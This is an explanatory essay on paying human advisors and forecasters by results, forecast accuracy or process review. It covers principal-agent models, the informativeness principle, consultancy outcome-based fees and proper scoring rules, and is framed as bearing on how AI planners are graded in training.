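# Paying human advisors and forecasters for outcomes or for process, and what it implies for training AI planners

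## Three things an advisor can be paid for

People, firms and governments pay advisors to tell them what to do and what to expect. The pay can depend on how things turn out for the client, on how accurate the advisor's forecast was, or on how good the advice looked when the advisor gave it. Each arrangement gives the advisor some reason to work hard and speak honestly, but also reasons to do something else. Economists study these incentives in principal-agent theory, which deals with delegating work to someone whose interests differ from one's own. AI researchers study similar incentives in systems that write plans for people to carry out, because developers train these systems by grading their output. A developer can grade a plan by what happened when somebody carried it out, or by what a judge thought of it beforehand, and training pushes the system towards whatever earns higher grades.

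Suppose the owner of a small manufacturing firm has money for one new product, either project A or project B. Each would earn her €1 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. She cannot tell which is more likely to succeed, so she hires an advisor who knows the trade. He looks into both and reports that A has a 60 per cent chance of success and B a 10 per cent chance. If she believes him, she builds A.

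The owner is the person or body that pays for advice and bears the consequences of following it. The advisor is anyone paid for a recommendation, a forecast or an investment choice. Economists call the owner the principal and the advisor the agent.

The owner could offer the advisor 2 per cent of the profit from whichever project she builds. This is result pay, which rises with how well things turn out for the client. She could instead use accuracy pay, which depends on how close his forecast came to what happened, whether or not the outcome was good for her. For example, she could pay him €20,000 minus a deduction that grows with the square of the difference between the chance he stated and the outcome. Or she could ask a retired engineer to read the report before she commits to anything and set the advisor's fee, up to €20,000, according to how thorough and well argued he finds the report.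 This is process-based pay, which depends on somebody's judgment of the advice or the work behind it and is unaffected by later events.

Suppose the engineer awards €15,000. The advisor, having said 60 and 10 per cent, then earns the following.

| What happens | Result pay | Accuracy pay | Process-based pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| She builds A and it succeeds | €20,000 | €16,800 | €15,000 |
| She builds A and it fails | €0 | €12,800 | €15,000 |
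| She builds B and it succeeds | €20,000 | €3,800 | €15,000 |
| She builds B and it fails | €0 | €19,800 | €15,000 |

Result pay and accuracy pay reward different things, although both are paid only after the outcome is known and could be called "paying for outcomes". If the owner builds B and it fails, she gets nothing from it and neither does an advisor on result pay, but an advisor on accuracy pay gets almost the full €20,000 because he said B would probably fail.

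The difference between result pay and accuracy pay matters once the advisor can influence the choice. By his own estimates, an advisor on result pay expects €12,000 if she builds A and €2,000 if she builds B, so he wants what she wants. On accuracy pay he expects €15,200 from A and €18,200 from B, because B will probably fail and that makes its result easier to predict. He could get her to build B by telling her that A has only a 5 per cent chance of success. The lie would not reduce his pay, because A would never be built and his forecast for it would never be tested.

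In the extreme example in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the best action has a highly uncertain outcome, while a bad action is certain to lead to one bad outcome. An expert paid for the accuracy of his forecast for the recommended action recommends the bad one. His pay, like that of the owner's expert, never depends on the option the client turned down. It might in some trades, such as screening private investments. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (2025) models that work and assumes that the investor eventually learns what a rejected company was worth, perhaps because a competitor funded it, so pay can depend on the return even after a "pass". The owner can't do the same for project A, because nobody else will build it if she turns it down.

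How a decision maker should pay an expert depends on what she asks him for. If she asks for forecasts and decides for herself, she needs to reward accuracy, as Chen et al. (2014) point out. If she asks for a recommendation, she needs to pay him so that he earns the most by recommending the action she would prefer.

### Why the client cannot simply pay for good advice

All of these contracts reward good advice indirectly. The owner cannot pay only for good advice because she does not see how hard the advisor worked, does not know what he knows, and cannot be sure how able he is. Projects can also fail despite good advice or succeed despite bad advice.

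The textbook problem is hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard. The advisor might spend three weeks with suppliers and customers or one afternoon at his desk, and the two reports could be the same length. *Agency Theory* (Eisenhardt, 1989), a review for management scholars, gives the example of a research scientist who works on a private project on company time, which management doesn't notice because the work is too complex. The client may also not know what proper work would cost. In *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), only the advisor knows what gathering the information costs, and the client must announce the payment formula without knowing this.

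Advice is also harder to verify than most work. An owner who orders a machine can inspect it, but Gromb and Martimort (2007) stress in *Collusion and the Organization of Delegated Expertise* that nobody else can verify the information an advisor produces, so he can report a finding he never made. Fund managers and chief executives are in a similar position. According to *Investment, rational inattention, and delegation*, much of what they learn about an investment is private and hard to communicate to the people whose money is at stake.

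An advisor's private knowledge would do little harm on its own, because an advisor who already knew the answer and had no stake in the decision could take a flat fee and tell the truth. If he has to spend effort or money to find the answer, a flat fee no longer works, since he can stay ignorant, report whatever he likes and collect the same amount.

Gromb and Martimort's model gives the cost of the combination. In a modified version of the example, only A is on offer, a failure would lose the owner €600,000, and her own guess is that A succeeds one time in three. At those odds she should not build it. The advisor can investigate at a cost to himself of €4,000, and his finding will be right three times in four. A favourable finding raises the chance of success to 60 per cent, which makes A worth building. The owner cannot see whether he investigated or what he found, and she cannot make him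 pay her if A fails.

The cheapest contract that gets her an honest investigation then pays him €36,000 if he recommends A and it succeeds, nothing if he recommends A and it fails, and €12,000 if he advises against it. If she cuts either payment, he does better to skip the work and guess. On average she pays €16,000 for €4,000 worth of work, which leaves him a surplus of €12,000. In general the surplus is

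$$\frac{\psi}{(1-\nu)(2\theta-1)}$$

where ψ is the cost of investigating, ν the chance of success before anyone investigates, and θ the probability that the finding is right. As θ falls towards one half, the investigation becomes little better than a coin toss, events say less and less about whether the advisor did it, and the surplus grows without limit. It also grows with ν, because "go ahead" becomes a safer bluff. A client may reasonably decide that advice at this price is not worth having, and Gromb and Martimort show when she should.

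The calculation assumes that the advisor is able to investigate. When a candidate overstates his skill and the client cannot check the claim, economists call the problem adverse selection. Osband (1989), in *Optimal Forecasting Incentives*, analysed a forecaster of unknown expertise who can make his forecast more precise at a cost. The client can verify neither the cost nor the precision. One remedy is to offer several contracts, so that forecasters reveal their skill by the one they pick. Osband found that this tends to be worth much less than making forecasters compete.

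Many clients also judge skill from a record of past forecasts, and forecasters know this. Deb (2018) starts from the observation that an expert's career depends on how able the public thinks he is, so he may choose predictions to inflate his reputation as well as to inform the client.

The results a client can observe depend partly on luck. If A has a 60 per cent chance of success, an owner who follows perfect advice still fails four times in ten. Suppose she thinks her advisor is equally likely to be an expert or someone who picks projects by tossing a coin. The expert's pick would succeed 60 per cent of the time and the coin-tosser's 35 per cent (the average of A and B). After one success, her confidence that she hired the expert should rise from 50 to about 63 per cent. After one failure, it should fall to about 38 per cent. Either result is weak evidence on which to base a fee, and a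 firm does not launch new products often enough to build a long record.

Economists usually deal with noise by bringing in more evidence. Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed independently in 1979 that an optimal contract ties pay to every outcome that carries information about what the agent did. These outcomes can include share prices of other firms that the manager cannot influence, an example from the background text to the economics award (Nobel Prize (2018)). If every manufacturer in the trade had a terrible year, A's failure is weaker evidence about the owner's advisor. In *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, Xia (2025) studied a principal who cannot base pay on what really happened, only on a noisy observation of it. An owner is in roughly this position if "success" means whatever the accounts show after three years.

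A principal can also pay an advisor for behaviour, which avoids waiting for events. Eisenhardt describes the choice as a trade-off. Paying for behaviour means spending money to observe it, while paying for outcomes means measuring them and shifting risk onto the agent, who usually wants compensation for bearing it. Paying for behaviour makes more sense when outcomes are uncertain, or when someone can specify in advance how to do the task properly, as with a cashier's job. The results of advice are highly uncertain, but hardly anyone can specify good advice beforehand, so the theory does not settle on one basis of pay for advisors.

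When the facts arrive late or never, a principal can compare an expert's advice with that of other experts instead. Martimort and Gromb, in *The Organization of Delegated Expertise*, argue that a principal should reward an expert when the facts or other experts' recommendations confirm his advice. In a later paper, they add the worry that experts who earn more by agreeing may coordinate their recommendations in advance.

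### Consultants, fund managers, forecasters and analysts

Management consultants have mostly charged for time. Hourly billing loosely resembles process-based pay, since the fee depends on the work done and not on what it led to, while the client's opinion of the report decides whether the firm gets another contract. 李 (2026), in *方法论没有死，价格死了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, calls the hour a proxy, because nobody could price insight directly and firms priced the time it took instead. Clients now press to pay for results, partly because AI tools have reduced the hours the work takes. A McKinsey partner said in November 2025 that about a quarter of the firm's global revenue came from arrangements tied to performance, according to Lider's *Konzultantske kuće pod pritiskom AI-ja mijenjaju model naplate*, a Croatian report that cites Business Insider.

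McKinsey looks like an exception. 李 cites figures from the industry body TSIA, in which outcome-based fees average 3 per cent of professional-services revenue, with a median of zero. 李 also cites an HFS Research survey in which 76 per cent of corporate buyers were open to outcome-based contracts but only 5 per cent had signed one. These figures are second-hand and may not measure the same thing; a contract with a tenth of the fee at risk could count towards McKinsey's quarter but not TSIA's 3 per cent. Still, the gap between buyers' interest and signed contracts is consistent with the obstacles. In a TSIA survey, fewer than one firm in ten recorded the client's starting position before a project began, and without that record nobody can tell what the consultant changed.

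Luck also affects what consultants earn when their fees depend on results. *Consulenza, l'AI cambia il modo di fatturazione delle grandi aziende*, Key4biz's summary of Financial Times reporting, notes that a sound strategy can run into a war, a tariff or resistance inside the client's own company. McKinsey reportedly plans to hold back more cash and pay its partners more in equity, because results-based fees make revenue harder to predict. The consultant now carries the risk, which is the transfer Eisenhardt describes.

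A hedge fund manager usually takes a fixed percentage of the money under management plus a share of the fund's gains, so a good part of the income is pay for results. The manager also makes the investments, so investors never need to see a stated probability and have none to score for accuracy.

A tournament forecaster is at the opposite end. Organisers ask many people for the probability of, say, a ceasefire by a given date, and rank them by accuracy. Someone who gave a disaster a high probability does well if it happens. A single forecast seldom affects whether a ceasefire happens, so the temptation that arose with projects A and B is mostly absent.

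Salaried analysts, such as those in an intelligence service, draw the same pay whatever happens, and their promotion depends on what superiors think of their work. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes a dispute over whether to judge analysts on how rigorously they weigh the evidence or on their predictive record. Defenders of process say that judging people on outcomes beyond their control rewards the lucky, while their opponents say that people end up following process rules by rote. Rewarding analysts for their predictive record is accuracy pay, in the terms used for the factory owner's advisor. An analyst who correctly foresees an invasion improves his record even though the invasion is bad for his government.

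Patil and colleagues observe that most systems are hybrids that lean towards either outcomes or process. Some financial firms, for example, limit the risks their investment staff may take and reward the returns they earn within those limits.

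## Paying advisors a share of the client's result

The simplest way to pay for results is a fixed sum plus a share of the client's gains. A larger share gives the advisor more reason to work but also makes more of his income depend on luck. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives the standard calculation of how large the share should be.

Suppose the factory owner hires a consultant to cut her running costs. The result, x, is the money she saves over the next year:

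$$x = e + \varepsilon$$

Here e is the consultant's effort, measured as the money it saves on average. The noise ε covers energy prices, strikes, mistakes in the accounts and anything else he does not control. It averages zero and has variance v. The owner sees x but neither of its parts. She pays the consultant a + bx, a fixed sum a plus a share b of the result.

Effort costs him ½ce² in time and trouble, so each further euro of savings is harder to find than the last. He also dislikes risk. Noise with variance v gives his pay a variance of b²v, and he would give up ½rb²v to be rid of it, where r is his aversion to risk. To him, the contract is therefore worth

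$$a + be - \tfrac{1}{2}ce^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}rb^2v$$

He adds effort until a little more would cost him as much as it brings in. This happens when ce = b, or e = b/c. The fixed sum has no effect on how hard he works, but it does affect whether he takes the job. The owner has to pay enough in total to cover his effort and his risk, so she ends up bearing both costs. She does best with the share that leaves the most after subtracting them from the savings:

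$$\frac{b}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{rb^2v}{2}$$

Raising b slightly adds savings at the rate 1/c and costs at the rate b/c + rbv. The two are equal when

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + rcv}$$

In this example, money is in units of €100,000, r = 2 and c = 1. If the factory's costs are fairly steady, with v = 0.5 (a standard deviation of about €71,000), the best share is one half. If they are erratic, with v = 4.5 (about €212,000), the best share is one tenth. The last column below shows the results when the owner of the erratic factory pays one half anyway.

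| Average over many years | Steady costs, share of one half | Erratic costs, share of one tenth | Erratic costs, share of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings from the consultant's effort | €50,000 | €10,000 | €50,000 |
| His share of them | €25,000 | €1,000 | €25,000 |
| Fixed sum he needs to accept | €0 | €4,000 | €100,000 |
| What the owner keeps | €25,000 | €5,000 | −€75,000 |

If the factory's costs are erratic and he gets the larger share, he works five times as hard, but he demands so much for bearing the risk that the owner loses money by hiring him. If she could see his effort, she could offer him a flat fee of €50,000, enough to cover the cost of his effort, on condition that he did €100,000 worth of work. She would keep the other €50,000. When she pays him a share instead, she gets only €25,000, even if the factory's costs are steady.

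If the consultant did not mind risk at all, r would be zero and the best share would be the whole result, however noisy it was. He would keep all the savings and pay the owner a fixed sum for the opportunity. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring such an agent's work brings no gain. A large consultancy is closer to this position than a lone advisor, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over many contracts. A lone advisor usually can't afford to take on the client's risk.

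The calculation assumes that pay should rise in a straight line with the result. James Mirrlees showed that in the same model a client can, in theory, do better with a flat wage and a severe penalty for an extremely bad result, because such results are strong evidence of slacking and almost never happen to someone who worked. Holmström calls this solution extremely unrealistic. He and Paul Milgrom argued in 1987 that it depends on an agent who chooses his effort once and cannot adjust it later. A salesperson with a monthly target can adjust, and may push sales into the next month if she has already met the target or is far short of it near the end of the month. A consultant with a bonus for reaching €100,000 of savings has the same reason to stop looking for more once he gets there, whereas under a constant share he earns the same amount from each additional euro saved.

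### Adding a review of the work

The owner does not have to rely on the savings alone. She could also ask the retired engineer to judge how good the consultant's work was and put some of the pay on his verdict. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out when a second measure of this kind helps. If y is the extra signal, it can make both parties better off if and only if it carries some information about effort that x does not already carry. This is the informativeness principle. A signal is useless when the joint probability of x and y, given effort e, splits into two factors,

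$$f(x,y;e) = g(x,y)\,h(x;e)$$

because y then appears only in the factor that effort does not affect. A second, sloppier count of the same savings would be useless in this sense. The engineer's verdict would not be, since he looks at the work itself.

The principle holds however noisy the signal is, and the linear model shows why even a risk-averse consultant need not refuse a fee that depends on an erratic judge. Suppose the engineer estimates the value of the consultant's effort with an error of variance w, independent of the noise in the savings, which has variance v. The owner can tie part of the fee to each measure and give the noisier one less weight. Together they then work like a single measure with variance vw/(v + w), which is smaller than either v or w.

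In the erratic factory, if the engineer's assessment is as unreliable as the savings figure (w = 4.5), the owner can raise the total share from 10 to about 18 per cent, split equally between the two measures. The amount she keeps then rises from €5,000 to about €9,100. If the assessment has ten times that variance, she still keeps about €5,400. Holmstrom concluded that both parties can benefit from even the most casual supervision.

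They benefit if the supervision is free. If the engineer charges €1,000, the owner should hire the first one but not the second. Holmstrom notes that the principle does not give the size of the gain, and he describes some ways to spend less on supervision. The owner could call in the engineer only after a poor result, or at random. She could also ask him for just a pass or fail, which often captures some of the benefit. My figures also assume that the consultant cannot impress the engineer with a handsome report, which is optimistic for most human reviewers.

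A signal can also be informative because it shows the part luck played in a result. Holmstrom's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in components he does not look after. If the owner can find out which component failed, she should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. This information also lets her get the same effort from him at lower cost.

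In the model, the client designed the contract, so she already knows how hard the advisor will work. But she must still pay him as if she were inferring his effort from the evidence, because he works hard only if slacking would make a low payment more likely.

Economists have treated the principle as unusually general. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* notes how much researchers have relied on it, for example when they test whether chief executives' contracts leave out useful signals. Holmstrom's proof requires the agent to have a single best level of effort under the contract, which he admitted is hard to establish except in particular cases. He also warned that an informative signal might not help a client who uses only simple contracts. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb add that the gains from a more precise measure can fall towards zero, which might justify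 letting some luck affect executives' pay.

### Finding out and choosing well

So far the consultant's effort has raised savings directly. An advisor's effort instead produces information, which is valuable only if it leads to a better choice. The client has to get the advisor to gather information and then to use or report it in her interest. Economists call this problem delegated expertise, after Demski and Sappington's *Delegated Expertise* (1987).

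Lambert (1986), in *Executive Effort and Selection of Risky Projects*, analysed an executive who must work to learn how profitable several projects are and then select one. Lambert showed that the executive and the principal will not always agree on which project is best. Depending on the conditions, the executive takes on too many or too few risky projects from the principal's point of view.

A share large enough to make the consultant search hard can also make him too cautious about which plan he recommends. Suppose he finds two plans. One is certain to save €100,000, and the other has an even chance of saving €300,000 or nothing. The owner can afford a bad year, so she prefers the risky plan, which saves €150,000 on average. At the risk aversion used above, a consultant with a half share values his part of the risky plan at about €32,000 and his part of the safe plan at €50,000, so he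 recommends the safe one. With a one-tenth share, he values them at about €12,800 and €10,000, so he recommends the risky one.

The advisor may err the other way when the best advice is to do nothing. If he discovers that the factory already buys its steel as cheaply as anyone, his share of the savings is zero, so he does better to propose some change and hope it saves money. Raising his fixed sum would not help, because he receives it whatever he recommends. The owner could pay a special fee for a finding that nothing needs changing, but if that fee is too generous, the advisor can collect it without investigating. Gromb and Martimort's contract for project A had to balance the same two temptations.

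Malcomson's *Principal and Expert Agent* gives the exact condition under which the client gains by allowing inefficient decisions, and also conditions under which good decisions and hard work do not conflict. An earlier version of the paper explains that distorting decisions can reduce the risk to a risk-averse advisor, whom the client has to pay for bearing it. The owner might therefore accept a consultant's slight bias towards safe plans because correcting it would cost more than the bias does.

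It is also unclear whether a client should pay more when events confirm the advice, as Martimort and Gromb propose. Köhler (2004), in *Optimal Incentive Contracts for Experts*, finds that paying this way is not optimal in general. He attributes its common use to clients not knowing what it costs an expert to make his information more precise.

One advantage of a constant share is that an advisor who does not mind risk will rank every plan in the same order as the client, because he receives the same fraction of each plan's result. In *Managerial Incentives*, Diamond (1995) argues that linear pay is close to the best contract for managers who both exert effort and make choices.

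### When the advisor knows which steps work

In both the formula and Eisenhardt's review, uncertainty is a reason not to pay advisors for results. But a client can pay for behaviour only if she knows which behaviour she wants.

Suppose the consultant has 20 days. A day on the factory's freight contracts might save €4,000 and a day on its production line €1,000, or the other way round. The consultant has studied the factory and knows which, but the owner doesn't. If she pays for specified work, she would sensibly ask for ten days on each, which saves €50,000. If she pays a share of the savings, he spends all 20 days on the better task and saves €80,000. The extra €30,000 is the value of his knowledge, which she loses if she sets his schedule.

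In *The Tenuous Tradeoff Between Risk and Incentives*, Prendergast (2000) argues that paying for results should be more common in uncertain conditions, which is the reverse of what the formula implies. In settled conditions, firms know what their workers should be doing, so they assign tasks and monitor them. In uncertain conditions, firms know less, so they delegate and pay for output to keep workers from abusing their freedom. Prendergast argues that this explains parts of the evidence on pay better than the standard model does.

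The two arguments are about different kinds of uncertainty. The variance v measures how much luck affects the result. A swing in energy prices raises v without making it harder to say what the consultant should do. Prendergast is concerned with uncertainty about what the worker should do, which does not appear in the formula. Advice usually involves a lot of both, so a client can't decide whether to pay a share of the result just from knowing that her business is unpredictable, and has to ask whether she could have written the consultant's instructions herself.

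Raith (2008), in *Specific knowledge and performance measurement*, puts both considerations into one model. Pay based on inputs, such as days worked or a reviewer's verdict, exposes the agent to the least income risk, but only pay based on output gets him to use his own knowledge efficiently. Raith finds that using both is generally best.

The engineer's review reduces the risk in the consultant's pay if the engineer can recognise good work. If he knows no more than the owner about which steps will save money, he will tend to reward the steps he has seen before, and a consultant who knows better will have some reason to take those familiar steps anyway. The review is still worth adding under the informativeness principle, but the consultant's pay needs to depend enough on the savings to make him use what he knows.

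### When the client measures only part of the result

A consultant paid a share of a factory's savings has no financial stake in anything the savings figure leaves out, such as late deliveries, the loss of good mechanics or wear on the machines. Holmström and Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991, using a model in which an agent divides his time between tasks, some easier to measure than others.

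Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who affects both the quantity sold, which the firm can measure perfectly, and the firm's reputation, which it can judge only from patchy customer feedback. If the two tasks did not compete for her time, the firm could set each incentive separately and pay her the full value of every sale. But when time spent on sales is time away from looking after customers, the firm should pay less than a sale is worth, even though it measures sales perfectly. With a lower commission, she gives up less income when she looks after customers. If reputation is essential and the firm cannot measure it at all, the best commission may be zero, because an agent who gets some satisfaction from the job will still do some work and can divide it sensibly between the two tasks.

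George Baker studied a related problem in 1992, in which the single available measure rewards the wrong things. A version of it for the factory needs no luck at all. Let the consultant spend effort e₁ on real improvements and e₂ on changes that lower this year's bills without doing the owner any good, such as moving an invoice into January. The savings figure is e₁ + e₂, and she benefits only from e₁. If each kind of effort costs him half its square, he does equal amounts of both, and e₁ = e₂ = b. She has to compensate him for all of it, so she is left with

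$$b - b^2$$

which is highest at b = ½. With no noise, the earlier formula would have given him the whole of the savings. A flawed measure has the same effect on the best share as a good deal of bad luck, and she keeps €25,000 where an accurate measure would have let her keep €50,000.

If the second kind of effort does harm, the share should be lower still. Suppose each euro of false savings costs her h euros later, because the consultant skipped maintenance and a machine broke down. The best share is then (1 − h)/2, which is one quarter when h is 0.5. Once h reaches 1, the best share is zero, and she should pay him a flat fee or nothing.

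Holmström connects this to several scandals. Wells Fargo pushed its branch managers to sell more products to each customer, and some of them opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million in profit, but led to $185 million in penalties and far greater damage to its reputation. Pressure on BP's exploration arm for measurable success probably contributed to the Gulf of Mexico oil spill, because slightly delaying the repair of a backup system looks nearly harmless at the time. Paying teachers based on test results is a milder case, since it favours mathematics over social skills, which are hard to test.

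Most employees receive fixed pay, and their employers direct their effort through job assignments and rules. A client has less control over an outside consultant's day, but she can write rules into the contract, for example that cuts to maintenance or safety inspections don't count as savings.

### A consultant on a share of savings

Suppose the owner agrees to pay the consultant 20 per cent of the reduction from last year's running costs of €2 million. The first problem is the baseline, because costs also change for reasons unrelated to his work. If orders drop and costs fall to €1.9 million without his help, he still earns €20,000. If his changes save €100,000 but energy prices add €150,000, costs rise to €2.05 million and he earns nothing. Last year's costs may also have been unusually high, which could be why she called him in, and in that case they would probably have fallen anyway.

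A better baseline is an estimate of what the factory would have spent without the advice, at this year's orders and prices. This follows the informativeness principle, because orders and energy prices help show how much of the result was luck. But the adjustment can go too far. Holmström advises against fully removing the effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay, because they should consider those prices when they invest. Likewise, a contract that values energy at last year's price gives the consultant too little reason to recommend insulation after the price has doubled.

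Everyone who could supply the figures has an interest in them. The consultant gains from a high baseline and the owner from a low one. Holmström encountered this problem in his first job, at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom, where he collected data for a central planning model. Factory staff asked him which numbers to enter so that their own plans would get enough resources. A consultant who calculates the savings himself is reporting the figures that determine his fee. Regulators forbid contingent fees for auditors partly because of conflicts like this.

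Thomas Lah, the executive director of TSIA, suggests that a firm should avoid result-based fees unless it meets three conditions, which 李 lists: it knows what the work will cost to deliver, it can agree with the client in advance on what counts as finished, and it knows what the client spends on the problem today. Most firms apparently don't meet them. In TSIA's survey, 71 per cent said they were better at telling a story about the value of their work than at delivering that value, and more than half could not consistently demonstrate the value they had promised.

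When the savings are counted matters almost as much. If the consultant cuts €100,000 a year from maintenance and a machine fails in the third year at a cost of €250,000, a 20% fee on first-year savings pays him €20,000, while the same fee on net savings over three years pays him €10,000. Holmström similarly argues for holding executives' shares back for longer when useful information arrives late. But over three years the factory will also have new products, prices and managers, so the consultant will be responsible for less of the result. According to Lider, consultancies argue that a strategy always reflects the market at the time they recommended it. The contract also has to specify what happens if the three-year total is negative, because a consultant who shares the gains but not the losses has a reason to gamble with the owner's money.

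The owner can use the remedies from the multitask model for late deliveries, lost mechanics and other damage that the accounts do not show. She can measure as much of this damage as possible, tie part of the advisor's pay to it, and forbid the most tempting false savings. She should then offer a smaller share of the remaining savings than she would if the accounts showed all the damage.

A consultant who only advises also depends on other people to carry the advice out. The factory's managers may ignore a good plan or botch it, and the savings figure will look the same as if the plan had been bad. The share itself makes this slightly worse, because if the owner gives the consultant half the savings, her own side keeps only half the benefit of its effort. Lider mentions one remedy: tying the consultant's fee to the same measures as the managers' bonuses. The consultant and managers would then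 want the same result, but any flaw in the measures would affect them both, and neither would have much reason to tell the owner about it.

The other remedy is to let the consultant carry out the plan himself. 李 lists the client's willingness to give up some control as one condition for result-based fees. Having the consultant run the plan makes it easier to tell who caused the savings, but the client is then hiring him to operate as well as advise, and she loses an independent check on whether the plan made sense.

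### What the consultancies report

McKinsey ties a quarter of its fees to performance, according to Michael Birshan, the firm's managing partner for the UK, Ireland and Israel, in Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money*. This is the most definite figure from any of the large consultancies. Birshan said that clients who once asked the price of a given scope of work now name the outcome they want, and that the fee depends mostly on whether McKinsey delivers it. These contracts still include some fixed costs, so less than a quarter of the firm's fees depends on results.

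City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey's business model and talent overhaul* gives a higher figure, putting performance-based bonuses at roughly a third of what clients pay, but the only source for that figure is one unnamed person. Miami Herald's *AI is forcing McKinsey, BCG, Bain to rethink consulting fees* still used Birshan's figure of a quarter in May 2026.

McKinsey's main rivals have published percentages that are easy to confuse with this one. Boston Consulting Group expects about 40 per cent of its revenue to come from AI-related work by the end of 2026, and Bain puts technology and AI at about 30 per cent of its business, according to Lider. Those figures describe what the firms sell, and clients could pay for all of it by the hour.

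In January 2026 McKinsey and Amazon's cloud business, AWS, set up the Amazon McKinsey Group, which charges by results for transformation projects worth more than $1 billion. 李 regards it as an experiment at the top of the market. *Indian IT firms see uptick in outcome-based deals driven by AI* (Malik, 2026) describes a similar move outside consulting, away from fixed prices and billing for time and materials.

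Fees that depend entirely on results are rare even among firms that sell AI agents. 李 reports that the billing company Orb studied 80 of these firms in 2026 and found that 95 per cent mixed several kinds of charge, while only 3.8 per cent charged purely by outcome. This fits the standard model, in which a seller who dislikes risk should receive a fixed sum and only part of the result. The model also gives large firms a reason to be the first to charge by outcome, because they can spread the risk over many clients. But none of the published figures include the size of the share, how the parties set the baseline or how long they waited before counting the savings, so they cannot show whether clients who pay for results get better advice.

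## Paying forecasters for accuracy with scoring rules

A client who wants a probability, and will make the decision herself, can pay for accuracy. Suppose the factory owner hires a forecaster to estimate the probability that the government will put a tariff on imported steel next year, and he answers p. A year later she pays him according to how far p was from what happened, counting a tariff as 1 and no tariff as 0. The formula she uses to set his payment is called a scoring rule.

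Deducting money in proportion to the gap between a forecaster's stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't) would reward him for exaggerating. If he believes the chance is 70 per cent, the gap will average 0.42 if he says so, but only 0.30 if he says 100 per cent.

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if any other statement gives them a worse expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn that some intuitively appealing rules, including a linear one, are not proper.

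Squaring the gap is enough to fix the problem. The result is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. If the forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, his expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not contain p, so his report cannot change it. The first is zero if he states his belief and positive if he states anything else, which proves that the rule is strictly proper. With a belief of 70 per cent, an honest report has an expected loss of 0.21. Reporting 90 per cent adds 0.04 and brings it to 0.25. (Gneiting and Raftery add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, which doubles the loss on a yes-or-no question.)

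The second term also makes forecasters hard to compare. It is largest for events that could go either way, so an expert on tariffs may score worse than a novice who forecasts whether it will snow in July. Gneiting and Raftery note that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of events. Meteorologists try to correct for difficulty by measuring improvement over a simple reference forecast, such as the historical average. But the corrected score is generally no longer proper, so forecasters can gain by misreporting. For the Brier version, that gain shrinks as the number of independent forecasts grows.

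The other common rule is the logarithmic one, in which the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. His expected score is

$$q\ln p + (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

and its slope, q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), is zero only at p = q. With a belief of 70 per cent, the expected loss is 0.61 for an honest report and 0.76 for a report of 90 per cent. The two rules differ most when a confident forecaster turns out to be wrong. Someone who said 99 per cent loses 0.98 under the Brier rule, where the maximum is 1, and 4.6 under the logarithmic rule. If he said 100 per cent, his logarithmic loss is infinite, so nobody can write the rule into a contract without some limit on extreme forecasts. Developers of large language models use the same formula in training, with the sign reversed, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions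 with proper scoring rules*, point out.

### One curve behind every proper rule

According to Border's *Convexity and incentive design*, the computer scientist John McCarthy described all the proper scoring rules for a finite set of outcomes in 1956 but gave no proof. Leonard Savage developed the result in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later made it rigorous and extended it to forecasts of any kind.

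Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes p and says so. Apart from some technical conditions, a rule for a yes-or-no event is proper if and only if G is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, and the scores are

$$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p)$$

for a tariff and no tariff respectively. The rule is strictly proper if G has no straight stretches.

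A drawing of the curve shows why. A forecaster who states p in effect chooses the straight line that touches the curve at p. The height of the line's left end is his score if there is no tariff, and the height of its right end is his score if there is one. His expected score is the line's height at his actual belief, q. A line that touches a convex curve never rises above it, so he can do no better than to state q. Conversely, every proper rule gives a convex curve. Each possible report gives a straight line, and an honest report gives the line that is highest at the forecaster's belief. Honest expected scores therefore follow the upper edge of a set of straight lines, which is convex.

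The gap between the line and the curve is the expected score a forecaster loses by misreporting. For small errors it is about ½G″(q)(p − q)², so the loss from an error of a given size depends on the curvature G″ at that level of belief. The Brier rule's curvature is 2 everywhere, so an error of four percentage points loses the same amount whether the forecaster believes 1 per cent or 50. The logarithmic rule's curvature is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at 50 per cent and about 100 at 1 per cent. Under this rule, a forecaster who says 5 per cent when he believes 1 loses about eight times as much as one who says 54 when he believes 50.

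The best curvature for a scoring rule depends on what the client will do with the forecast. Suppose a tariff would cost the owner €100,000 unless she stockpiles steel beforehand, and stockpiling costs €50,000 whether or not the tariff comes. She should stockpile if the chance of a tariff is above 50 per cent. If the true chance is 70 per cent, a forecast of 90 does her no harm because she stockpiles either way, but if it is 55, a forecast of 45 leads her to the wrong decision. Gneiting and Raftery, building on work by Mark Schervish, explain that a proper rule is a mixture of bets at different thresholds like hers, and the curvature is the weight on each. The Brier rule weights all thresholds equally. The logarithmic rule puts most of the weight on thresholds near 0 and 1, which suits a client guarding against rare disasters.

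### Honesty is cheap and research is not

Border notes that a proper rule stays proper if the client multiplies it by any positive number or adds a constant. So if the forecaster already has a belief and no reason to hide it, paying one cent per unit of score is, in theory, enough to get him to report it honestly.

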